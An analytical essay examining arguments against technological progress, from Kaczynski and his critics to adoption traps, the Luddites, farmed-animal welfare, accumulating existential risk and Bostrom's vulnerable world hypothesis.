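He also compared modern Americans with nineteenth-century pioneers, who lived through rapid change and often had no neighbours for miles, yet seemed confident and optimistic. He inferred that change does no harm when people feel they are making it themselves. The comparison relies on an impression of the period rather than measurement, and it does not support his conclusion very well. The pioneers carried factory-made rifles and axes, and later sent their crops to market by rail. If they satisfied the need for real goals, they did so while using industrial products.

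Kaczynski wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were satisfied, because he considered it demeaning to find fulfilment in surrogate activities. Happiness surveys therefore could not refute his whole argument, because this objection rests on a standard of value. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) argues that this standard makes technology bad almost automatically.

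Moen's best evidence is a passage in which Kaczynski admits that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that he could accept it stoically as part of the nature of things. Kaczynski says modern people feel humiliated by nuclear accidents and pollution because other people impose these on them. Moen asks why modern people could not be stoical too. Kaczynski worried that people now depend on power plants that might fail, but he did not worry that they once depended on rain that might not come. If harms from nature barely count, preventing them is barely a benefit, so technology will be judged unfavorably however many it prevents.

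One of Moen's other examples relies on a misreading of Kaczynski. Moen quotes him as saying that the freedom to go and live in the wild is worthless because society grants it, but the passage is about proposals that society should give people chances to exercise the power process. Kaczynski's objection to the option of leaving was that very little wild country remains.

Republican political philosophy offers a more respectable reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is used kindly. An employer or a government may have such power, but a drought does not. Kaczynski's definition of freedom is similar, and could justify saying that dependence on a company is a loss of freedom while dependence on rain is not. It could not justify ignoring the child who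 dies of an infection, and Moen is right that Kaczynski was comparing the quality of whole lives. Arbitrary power also existed long before factories, when people were subject to chiefs, husbands and masters. Republicans draw a different practical conclusion from Kaczynski's, which is to make power accountable through laws, courts and elections.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, disputes that technology reduces freedom. In The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right*, he points to the billions of people who leave mountain shacks for cities. They know they are giving up clean air and a close community, but they go because the city offers more choices. Kelly thinks that Kaczynski, alone in his cabin, mistook wide latitude among a few choices for freedom. But Kelly measures freedom by the number of options, while Kaczynski meant control over the necessities of life. A migrant to the city may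 gain many options while depending on a landlord for shelter and an employer for food. Still, people who have tried both lives are good judges of the trade, and so many of them choose the city that Kaczynski's ranking of control above options cannot be the usual one.

Moen concludes that two of Kaczynski's worries still hold without Kaczynski's standards: nobody can predict the long-term effects of a new technology, and groups that hold back lose ground to groups that do not. Kaczynski's 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, develops the second worry into a claim that the system will destroy itself. Kelly also accepts that optional tools can become hard to refuse, which weakens his own argument from what people choose.

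### When refusing a tool stops being an option

Kelly takes the fact that people keep embracing technology as further proof that its gains exceed its losses. That inference is safe for someone living alone on an island, but it can fail when one person's use of a tool makes things worse for people who don't use it.

Suppose that Anna and Ben are accountants who compete for the same clients, and each can buy a phone on which clients may call at night. Each starts with a working life worth 3 points. Owning a phone lowers this by 1 point because of lost evenings. If only one of them has a phone, that person takes 2 points' worth of business from the other. In each cell, Anna's result comes first.

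| | Ben has no phone | Ben buys a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has no phone | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Anna buys a phone | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben has no phone, Anna gets 4 points by buying one and 3 by not buying. If he has one, she gets 2 by buying and 1 by not buying. Ben faces the same choice, so both buy and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 each if neither had bought. Neither has made a mistake, and a survey of purchases would show that accountants like phones but would not reveal this loss.

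Suppose the phone also has a direct benefit d, besides the business t it takes from a rival, and that it costs c. Each accountant buys if d + t is greater than c. Once both have bought, the business taken cancels out, and they are better off only if d is greater than c. The tool is therefore a trap when c lies between d and d + t. With d at 0, as in the table, the phone is a trap. With d at 1.5, both accountants buy and both finish with 3.5, so competition has spread a good invention. The argument therefore counts only against tools whose main advantage is over other people. A vaccine, by contrast, also protects people who have not had it.

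Kaczynski described several cases of this kind. A small business must adopt new equipment to stay competitive, and if most children go through a programme that makes them keen to study, parents who refuse it will have a child who cannot find work. In his main example, the car, people who walked lost nothing at first. Once enough people drove, employers and shops moved out of walking distance, and walkers became worse off than before anyone owned a car. In the table, the only person to refuse gets the worst result, but with cars this result gets worse over time as people rebuild towns around driving.

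There is some evidence that such traps exist. In a 2023 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if other students kept using it. But the same students would on average pay about $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. An ordinary market study would have used the first number and concluded that TikTok was valuable to its users. The result shows that people may pay to keep a product they wish did not exist, but it comes from students judging one month without two apps, so it is weak evidence about electricity or antibiotics.

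Anna and Ben would both vote for a rule against calls at night. The natural remedy for an adoption trap is a collective decision about a particular tool, such as a limit on working hours or a street closed to cars. Amish communities make such decisions, and their North American population has roughly doubled every twenty years. They are a counterexample to the claim that refusal has become impossible, although they can rely on outsiders for hospitals, customers and defence.

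Kaczynski replied that no such rule lasts. He compared freedom to a weak landowner whose stronger neighbour settles for half of what he first demanded, then keeps returning with new demands until nothing remains. The comparison assumes that every compromise leads to further losses. Even if that were true, it would not justify ending technology in general, because most inventions do not take away people's freedom, and some give people the time and security to pursue their own goals.

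### The Luddites and the division of the gains

An adoption trap can leave everyone worse off, but a more common complaint is that new machines make some people better off at the expense of others. Opponents argue that owners take the gains while workers bear the losses, and that it is unjust to impose heavy losses on some people to enrich others, even if total income rises. They conclude that people should resist the machines.

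The Luddites' demands were more specific than their reputation suggests. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in 1811, knitters had used stocking frames for some two hundred years and did not want to abolish them. They broke the frames of employers who paid less than the customary rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or made cheap stockings from cut and sewn cloth that fell apart. In 1812 they also petitioned for a law to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill.

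The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, objected to the machines themselves. A sixteenth-century law prohibited gig mills, and croppers spent years asking Parliament to enforce it, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Some would have accepted a compromise. According to the historian E. P. Thompson, proposals in the trade included introducing the machines gradually and taxing machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support men looking for work. The government made frame-breaking a capital offence and sent more than 12,000 troops. The Luddites also used violence against people, and in April 1812 a group murdered the mill owner William Horsfall.

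In *Power and Progress* (2023), a study of a thousand years of new technology, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that British workers gained little from industrial machinery for most of a century. According to the economist Robert Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90% and real wages by 123%.

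Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains only if new technology creates tasks for people as well as automating existing ones, and if workers have enough bargaining power. Neither condition was reliably met before 1840. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which at first raised the demand for hand weavers. Displaced workers then crowded into weaving, and power looms later took over the work. Workers could not legally organize to raise wages until 1824. After 1840, the railways and engineering works created many new kinds of jobs, while unions grew and Parliament limited working hours. *Technique and Control* gives a similar account, in which owners took the early gains, and reform movements and unions later won workers a larger share.

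These figures make the timing look more certain than it is. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, uses different prices and finds a larger rise in wages before 1840. Long wars with France and a fast-growing population also held wages down, independently of machines. Weavers' real wages fell by about half between 1806 and 1820, but in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and well over 200,000 hand looms, so the power loom cannot have caused most of that fall. The delay probably occurred, but machines were only one of its causes.

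A delay of sixty years is longer than a working life. A cropper who lost his trade in 1812 got nothing from the wages of 1880, and it was reasonable for him to resist. But it does not follow that Britain should have done without the machines. Suppose, for example, that a machine adds £1,200 a year to the income of a rich owner and takes £50 a year from each of 20 weavers who earn £100. Total income rises by £200, but total welfare almost certainly falls, because losing half of a small income hurts each weaver far more than extra money helps the owner. A ban would prevent this harm. Judged by income alone, though, it would be better to tax the owner £1,000 a year and pay the money to the weavers, which would leave them no poorer and the owner £200 richer.

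Acemoglu and Johnson also want to encourage companies to develop machines that make workers more productive instead of machines that replace them. They still criticize how societies use technology, not technology itself. Their hardest case is the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning raw cotton that came into use in the American South in the 1790s. It made cotton so profitable that planters extended slavery across the region, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Farmers kept using the gin after slavery was abolished.

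An obvious weakness of steering technology is that the people who gain from a machine often have the most influence over the rules. The Luddites, for example, asked for regulation, and the government sent soldiers. If workers have no realistic hope of compensation, the choice may be between the machine without the tax and no machine, and the weavers in the example above should then prefer no machine. So the evidence on distribution usually, but not always, supports steering. In the exceptions, it supports resisting a particular machine at a particular time. Stopping all development would leave today's inequalities in place and deprive poor people of inventions that could help them.

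### Farmed animals

Animals do not share in most of the gains. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, roughly nine in ten of them chickens. About 33 billion farmed land animals are alive at any moment, including some 27 billion chickens. Estimates are near 100 billion for farmed fish and 230 billion for farmed shrimp, but researchers derive these from the weight of the harvest, and true numbers could easily be half or double. Most farmed chickens, pigs and fish live on crowded industrial farms, which depend on modern breeding, feed and drugs.

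The argument from these numbers is that animal suffering matters morally, that modern technology has created a vast amount of it, and that this suffering outweighs what people have gained. The last premise is disputed, and one critic of technology tried to check it with a public spreadsheet. For humans, the spreadsheet multiplies population by life expectancy, quality of life and moral value, then subtracts the result for 10,000 BC from the result for today. It makes similar calculations for wild animals, domestic animals and fish, giving domestic animals a negative quality of life. The critic expected the total to be positive only if animals had an incredibly low moral value. With the values the critic found intuitive, the total was still positive, and the critic concluded that the case against technology should not rest on utilitarian calculations.

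A simplified version of the calculation assumes that the quality of a human life was 1 in 10,000 BC and is still 1 now, so progress has made no one's life better. The human population in 10,000 BC was a few million, which is small enough to ignore, so the human gain is about 8 billion units a year. It also assumes that a farmed animal's life is as bad as a human life is good, with a quality of −1. The answer then depends on the animal's moral weight, or how much its welfare counts compared with a human's. The table gives the total in billions of units.

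| Average moral weight of an animal | Counting land animals only | Counting farmed fish and shrimp too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +7.7 | +4.4 |
| 0.1 | +4.7 | −28 |
| 0.25 | −0.3 | −83 |

The total turns negative at a weight of about 0.24 if only land animals are counted, and at about 0.02 if fish and shrimp are included at the same weight. If human life is now twice as good as it was, both thresholds double. Giving a shrimp the same weight as a pig is crude, but the table shows how easily the result reverses. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave a central estimate of a chicken's capacity for welfare as about a third of a human's. At that weight, chickens alone would outweigh the human gain. But its range for chickens ran from almost zero to nearly nine-tenths, which is wide enough to support either a positive or a negative total.

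This version omits life expectancy because it compares one year with another. A chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks and a person about 73 years, so multiplying by length of life would make each person count about 600 times as much as each chicken, before any judgement about moral weight. But farmers replace the chickens after every slaughter, so the amount of suffering in a shed stays about the same throughout the year.

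The simplified version also leaves out wild animals. The spreadsheet counts their decline as a loss, which assumes that their lives were good. Many wild animals die of hunger, disease or parasites soon after birth, and some philosophers suspect that the average wild animal's life contains more suffering than pleasure. If they are right, the decline of wild populations reduced suffering. Whether the decline is a gain or a loss is too uncertain for it to settle the balance.

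Quality of life stays at 1 throughout the table, so the human total rises only because the population grows from a few million to eight billion. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, this is a huge benefit. On a person-affecting view, creating additional people adds nothing, so the 8 billion units disappear. A strict version of that view would also exclude the chickens, since farmers bred them into existence. But many people hold that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one is not good. On their view, the animals still count and the additional people do not, so the total is negative if animals have any moral weight above zero.

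Others reject judging technological progress by whether its total benefits exceed its harms. Someone who thinks it wrong to confine billions of animals for cheap meat will not change their mind on hearing that the meat feeds a large population, just as few people would accept slavery on learning that it was profitable. Pointing out that nature has always been cruel does not answer this objection either, because people are responsible for what they do to animals and not for what parasites do.

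The decision about further progress depends on what that progress would change, whatever the total for the past. People tend to eat more meat as they grow richer, so economic growth in poor countries will probably increase the number of farmed animals. Technology could also reduce that number. Companies have sold small amounts of meat grown from cells since 2020, and hatcheries can now identify male chicks in the egg instead of killing them after they hatch. A pessimist may reply that new foods will add to meat consumption instead of replacing it, and so far nobody has shown otherwise. But governments can also act against the farms directly, as the European Union did when it banned barren cages for laying hens from 2012. A general halt to technology would not help the 33 billion animals already on farms or the ones that replace them.

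## Arguments that continued development ends in catastrophe

Someone who accepts that progress makes life better may still oppose it because they expect it to end in disaster. This expectation justifies general opposition only if it is strong. If catastrophe is merely possible, society can weigh each technology's danger against its benefits, but this weighing matters much less if continued development makes catastrophe certain or nearly certain. Supporters of this stronger claim, called conditional inevitability, use arithmetic to show that a constant risk must end in catastrophe, and they argue from competition and from chance that the risk will stay high.

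### Risk that accumulates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and its chance of lasting thirty would be about 0.4%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, e^(−X), allows the risk to change over time. If X is the hazard rate summed over a limited period, the formula gives the chance of surviving that period. If the hazard rate at some moment is h, the chance of surviving a short interval dt is about 1 − h dt, which is almost the same as e^(−h dt). The chance of surviving many intervals in a row is found by multiplying these terms, which adds their exponents. Ord's one in six corresponds to an X of 0.182 for the century, since e^(−0.182) is about 5/6.

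The hazard rate can fall and still not fall fast enough. The table starts from Ord's figure and follows three invented patterns.

| Amount added to X in century n | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 1,000 centuries | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.182 every century | 16% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.182 ÷ n | 59% | 26% | 0 |
| 0.182 at first, halving every century | 69% | 69% | 69% |

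In the middle row, the risk shrinks towards zero, but catastrophe is still certain eventually because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and therefore X, has no upper limit. In the bottom row, humanity has a better than two-in-three chance of never suffering a catastrophe. The argument therefore fails if people can reduce the hazard rate quickly enough, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they can.

Ord himself expected the high risk to be temporary. He attributed most of it to AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). The AI risk comes largely from the transition to advanced AI, so a civilization that survives the transition should not face the same one-in-ten risk again a century later. If the AI risk comes only once and the rest recurs, the recurring risk is about 7.4% a century, and the chance of lasting ten centuries rises from 16% to 42%.

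Multiplying 5/6 by itself also treats one in six as a known frequency, like the odds on a die, when it is closer to a summary of one person's uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in three every century or zero would estimate the first century's risk at one in six, the same as Ord. But this forecaster would put the chance of lasting ten centuries at about 51%, because they see a 50% chance that there is no risk in any century.

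Defenders of the argument can reply that each century will bring new inventions with dangers of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that if AI greatly accelerated invention, the annual risk of global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years, though it adds that technology can also protect against catastrophe. Even a long dangerous period does not make catastrophe certain if the period ends. For example, a risk of 1% a year for fifty years leaves about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

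*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, counts risk per invention rather than per year. It estimates that people may have made as many as a billion inventions and discoveries. If every batch of 100,000 had a 99.993% chance of being harmless, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving this long. The essay projects that in 200 years people might make three billion inventions a year, and at the same odds they would have only a 12% chance of surviving one such year. But 99.993% is only the lowest figure that makes our survival so far more likely than not. If the risk per batch were a thousand times lower, our survival so far would be even more likely, and the chance of surviving that future year would be 99.8%. The accumulation argument therefore needs an independent reason to think that the danger will persist.

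### Competition between groups that cannot hold back

Kaczynski looked for that reason in natural selection. Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, applies the idea to what he calls self-propagating systems, meaning anything that tends to promote its own survival and growth. Wolf packs are an example, and so are nations, companies and political parties. His argument has four main steps:

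1. Groups that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for the long term defeat groups that hold back.
2. Groups come to depend on the conditions in which they compete, because resources spent on preparing for collapse are resources that rivals spend on growth.
3. Fast transport and communication let groups operate across the whole planet, and selection concentrates power in a small number of them.
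4. With modern technology, these few will compete until they push conditions on Earth beyond what complex societies, or complex forms of life, can survive.

Kaczynski illustrates the first step with small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food and support a larger army. If one kingdom spares its trees for the sake of the future, its neighbours conquer it. Reckless kingdoms take over the region, the forest disappears, and they all collapse. In the past such a collapse was local, but he thinks the next one will not be, because the world is now complex and tightly linked, conditions in which engineers expect a small fault to bring down a whole industrial plant.

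Kaczynski argues that catastrophe would not be prevented if the rivals made an agreement or if one of them won and ruled alone. He points out that the great powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons, and he expects a united world to be unstable because it would still be complex and tightly linked. Its internal factions would start fighting once they had no outside enemy, and new groups such as drug cartels or political movements would keep arising to challenge it. The cells of a mammal's body do cooperate without any outside threat, but he says evolution produced that cooperation through many millions of trials on large populations. By contrast, he says, there will be at most a few hundred global powers, and after a handful of failures there may be none left for selection to act on.

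Kaczynski admits that he cannot prove his propositions and offers them as intuitively plausible. The first step does describe a real pressure, the same adoption trap the two accountants faced, but on a larger scale and with later damage. However, this pressure creates only a tendency, which is much weaker than a near certainty, and rivals have sometimes restrained themselves.

Nuclear weapons are the most famous of these, though not the best test. As Bostrom notes, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But a state that attacks a nuclear power can expect retaliation within the hour, so even a government that didn't care about the long term would have reason to hold back. This restraint is evidence that competition does not always reward aggression, but not that rivals will give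 up a present advantage to prevent a distant harm.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a better test because their damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rival governments agreed to phase them out, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned gas, much of it from eastern China, and within about two years the emissions had fallen again. By Kaczynski's reasoning the cheats should have won, but they did not, because the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it and poorer countries received help with the cost. Substitutes were also fairly cheap, and the largest producers expected to sell them.

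Other cases are closer to what he predicted. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising through three decades of climate treaties. The record suggests that rivals can restrain themselves when they give up little by doing so and cheating is easy to see, and that they often fail otherwise.

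Tokugawa Japan also provides a partial test of Kaczynski's claim that peace breaks down without an outside enemy. The shoguns ruled from 1603 to 1868 with little foreign contact and hardly any war after the first decades. Builders had stripped many of the country's forests by the late seventeenth century, but the forests recovered after the authorities limited logging and, later, planted trees on a large scale. The arrangement ended after American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, which is what Kaczynski would expect of a restrained society with unrestrained neighbours. But a united world would have no neighbours, and Japan's factions kept the peace for more than two centuries, which is some evidence against his claim.

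The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from collapse to extinction. Kaczynski expects global competition to alter the climate, the atmosphere and the oceans so drastically that perhaps only bacteria, algae and other simple organisms will survive. But industrial powers that destroy what they depend on also lose the ability to do further damage. He suggests that the ancient Maya probably met a fate similar to that of the forest kingdoms. Their cities did collapse, but the forest grew back and millions of Maya live in the region today. To cause extinction, competition would have to kill everyone before it wrecked the economies that made it so destructive. Weapons might do that, but gradual environmental degradation is much less likely to.

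He also dismisses plans for a stable world order on the grounds that nobody can predict the long-term behaviour of a complex system. If so, nobody can predict with near certainty that the present order will destroy all complex life. As further support, he cites the absence of radio signals from other civilizations, which may all have destroyed themselves in the same way. The silence fits equally well with the idea that technological civilizations hardly ever arise. Even if he is right about competition, general opponents face a difficulty, since a country that gave up advanced technology would be in the position of the kingdom that spared its trees.

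### The urn of inventions

An unlucky discovery might also cause catastrophe, without any such struggle. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot return a ball to the urn by un-inventing a technology.

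Bostrom's main example is about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and if he had said nothing, someone else would soon have discovered it. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Eventually, people who held a grudge or wanted to cause destruction would have started blowing up cities.

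The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. It is the claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is now in this condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve cooperation problems when states' vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary widely. Many people and governments act out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

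Devastation here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Nearly seven billion people would survive. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that refers to existential catastrophe, but he does not rely on it.

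He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The right-hand column gives the main remedy he considers for each.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology without recognising a hidden danger | A physics experiment turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, with limited hope of success |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
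| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could wipe out by striking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, with national regulation |

Type 0 has come closer to reality than it might seem. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it could not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons. The actual force was 15 megatons, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would play no part in the reaction did contribute to it. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

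Type 1 depends on how many people would misuse the technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He expects that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful a future weapon will be. Devastation might require a thousand attackers or only one. Suppose the number required could fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would change the outcome in about 5% to 10% of cases.

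Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The argument that catastrophe is inevitable fails if no possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, or if civilization leaves the semi-anarchic condition before inventing one.

### Why Bostrom does not propose an end to technology

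Bostrom draws conclusions about government because of the condition about leaving semi-anarchy. In principle, he says, people could make a vulnerable world safe by restricting technology, by changing human motives, or through policing or global governance. He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so stopping it altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support not developing particular inventions, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which would make bombs easier to build. But if attack always remains easier than defence, slowing dangerous inventions only delays the danger. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could hold back one dangerous branch of technology without holding back others, as Clancy recounts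 in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

Changing people's motives would not achieve much either. If a single attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, the change would have to reach everyone. In type 2b, people act out of ordinary self-interest, and Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income would persuade half the world's population to do something slightly harmful.

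That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world income. The system would have to exist before it was needed, because a dangerous discovery might spread within days and building the system would take years. Policing would not restrain states, so the world would also need an authority that could stop them from using destructive technologies or tolerating their use. Bostrom thinks the two together would make it safe to continue technological development even in a vulnerable world. He acknowledges that both could have terrible consequences, and says only that the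 vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason in their favour.

This is almost the opposite of opposing technological progress in general. Anyone who cites the hypothesis to oppose all technological progress has to explain why ending invention would be easier to enforce worldwide than controlling a few dangerous activities, since ending invention would presumably require at least as much policing.

### Whether invention resembles an urn

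Real inventions affect one another, whereas the simplest version of the urn treats each ball as a complete surprise, unrelated to the others. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make an engineered virus harmless, so a ball that would have been black becomes white if its antidote comes out first. The essay adds that if every black ball has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, so that a danger and its antidote are more likely to arrive together.

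This is true, but the effect is small. If people draw one ball at a time from an urn of 1,000 that holds one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes out before the antidote half of the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in only 0.9% of cases, so the chance that the black ball comes first falls from 50% to about 49.5%. Drawing faster helps more if a dangerous invention takes years to do its damage, because it also brings the antidote sooner.

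One commenter on the essay replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. A defence may have to work everywhere, all the time, against a weapon that someone may need to use only once. The covid pandemic supports this. Scientists designed one of the main vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but by the time mass vaccination began that December, more than 1.5 million people had died. The essay also assumes that a civilization with all possible technologies would be stable, and infers from this that every danger has an antidote. That assumption is very close to what the argument is meant to show, and Bostrom suspects there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons.

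In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that invention is much less random than drawing from an urn. A car breakdown looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic has a mental map of the parts and knows which ones tend to fail. Ćirković proposes a similar map of possible technologies, which would show which ones are black balls so that people could avoid them. Scientists did something like this in December 2024, when 38 researchers warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody has made one, and the researchers, some of whom had hoped to, recommended that nobody try.

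Bostrom partly anticipates the point by suggesting that we imagine balls whose texture hints at their colour, and strings that pull some balls out along with others. The harder problem is that people may be unable to see some dangers until they understand the science. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in it, and once they learn enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilization could think itself safe until it discovered otherwise. Mapmakers on that planet could find the danger only by learning the chemistry needed to start the fire, and publishing their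 map would reveal it to everyone else.

Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "friendly world", in which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make ruin almost inevitable, even under present conditions. He thinks most people assume a friendly world without arguing for it. Evidence can make either view more or less plausible, but it is hard to see what would settle the matter. Inventing a cheap means of destroying civilization would refute the friendly view, though it would not prove that the discovery had been nearly inevitable. Continued survival would not refute the vulnerable view, because such a technology might still be undiscovered, or governments might already have done enough to prevent the disaster. The past offers some evidence, since a disaster on the scale of Bostrom's definition would have left survivors to record it and no invention has yet caused one, but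 this evidence mainly concerns the kinds of technology people have already tried.

### Whether the remedy is worse than the danger

According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, states committed all the human actions that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government with total surveillance would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and would want to suppress any invention that might create rivals. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself and an AI system that watched everybody and could send armed police. The essay considers such a system a grave danger in its own right. The Mongol example does not count against global governance, because a world authority should prevent states from conquering one another,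 so Cambodia is the more worrying precedent.

A commenter objected that the essay attacks a plan that Bostrom analyses without endorsing. The essay's author conceded some loose wording but defended the narrower claim that vaccines and protective equipment might be enough even if an easily made virus could kill billions. The commenter answered that the virus would then not be a type 1 vulnerability, because the definition covers only technologies that make devastation extremely likely in the world as it is. This is correct, but it doesn't settle how many real technologies fit the definition, and the need for mass surveillance depends on that number.

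Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people surveillance is meant to catch. His example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watched Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. The mechanism is believable, but a fictional character is weak evidence for it. If Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual is right, doubling it would also change the risk by only 5% or 10%. The danger that a world government would become a tyranny is a stronger objection than the danger that it would create more terrorists.

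Whether surveillance and global governance are worth adopting depends roughly on three probabilities. Let v be the probability that the world is vulnerable, s the chance that these measures would then prevent devastation, and q the chance that they would lead to a lasting tyranny. If devastation and tyranny are equally bad, the measures are worth adopting only if v × s is greater than q. With v at 20% and s at 50%, q would have to be below 10%. But tyranny may be worse, because a world tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, whereas Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. Anyone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term future should therefore demand a much lower q.

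Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it can run, with each seeing only the information it needs. Nielsen is reluctant to accept such a regime but thinks the idea, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", deserves research. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and that serious abuses by such companies seem rare. This is only partly reassuring, because Apple cannot arrest its customers and they can buy a different phone.

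## What follows if extinction cannot be avoided

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, it would not follow that people should oppose technology. Humanity will almost certainly die out some day, if only because the Sun is brightening and will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Few people think this is a reason to stop inventing things. The case against technology depends on whether further development changes when humanity dies out.

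### What sets the date of the end

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord distinguishes two kinds of end to civilization. An exogenous end comes on a date that progress does not affect, as when an asteroid strikes or the Sun burns out. An endogenous end comes when civilization reaches some point in its development, perhaps by fighting a nuclear war, using up its resources or collapsing under its own bureaucracy. In the simplest case, a certain invention always leads to extinction soon afterwards, so bringing all progress forward by a year also brings extinction forward by a year.

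An invented example shows how much this matters. Human welfare is 1 unit this year and rises by 1 unit a year until it reaches 10, and humanity dies out at the end of that year. Total welfare is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. The table gives the total if people advance all progress by a year, delay it by a year, or stop it for good.

| | The end has a fixed date | The end comes with the technology of level 10 |
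|---|---|---|
| No change | 55 | 55 |
| Progress one year ahead | 65 | 54 |
| Progress one year behind | 46 | 56 |
| Permanent stop at level 1 | 10 | 1 for each year humanity lasts |

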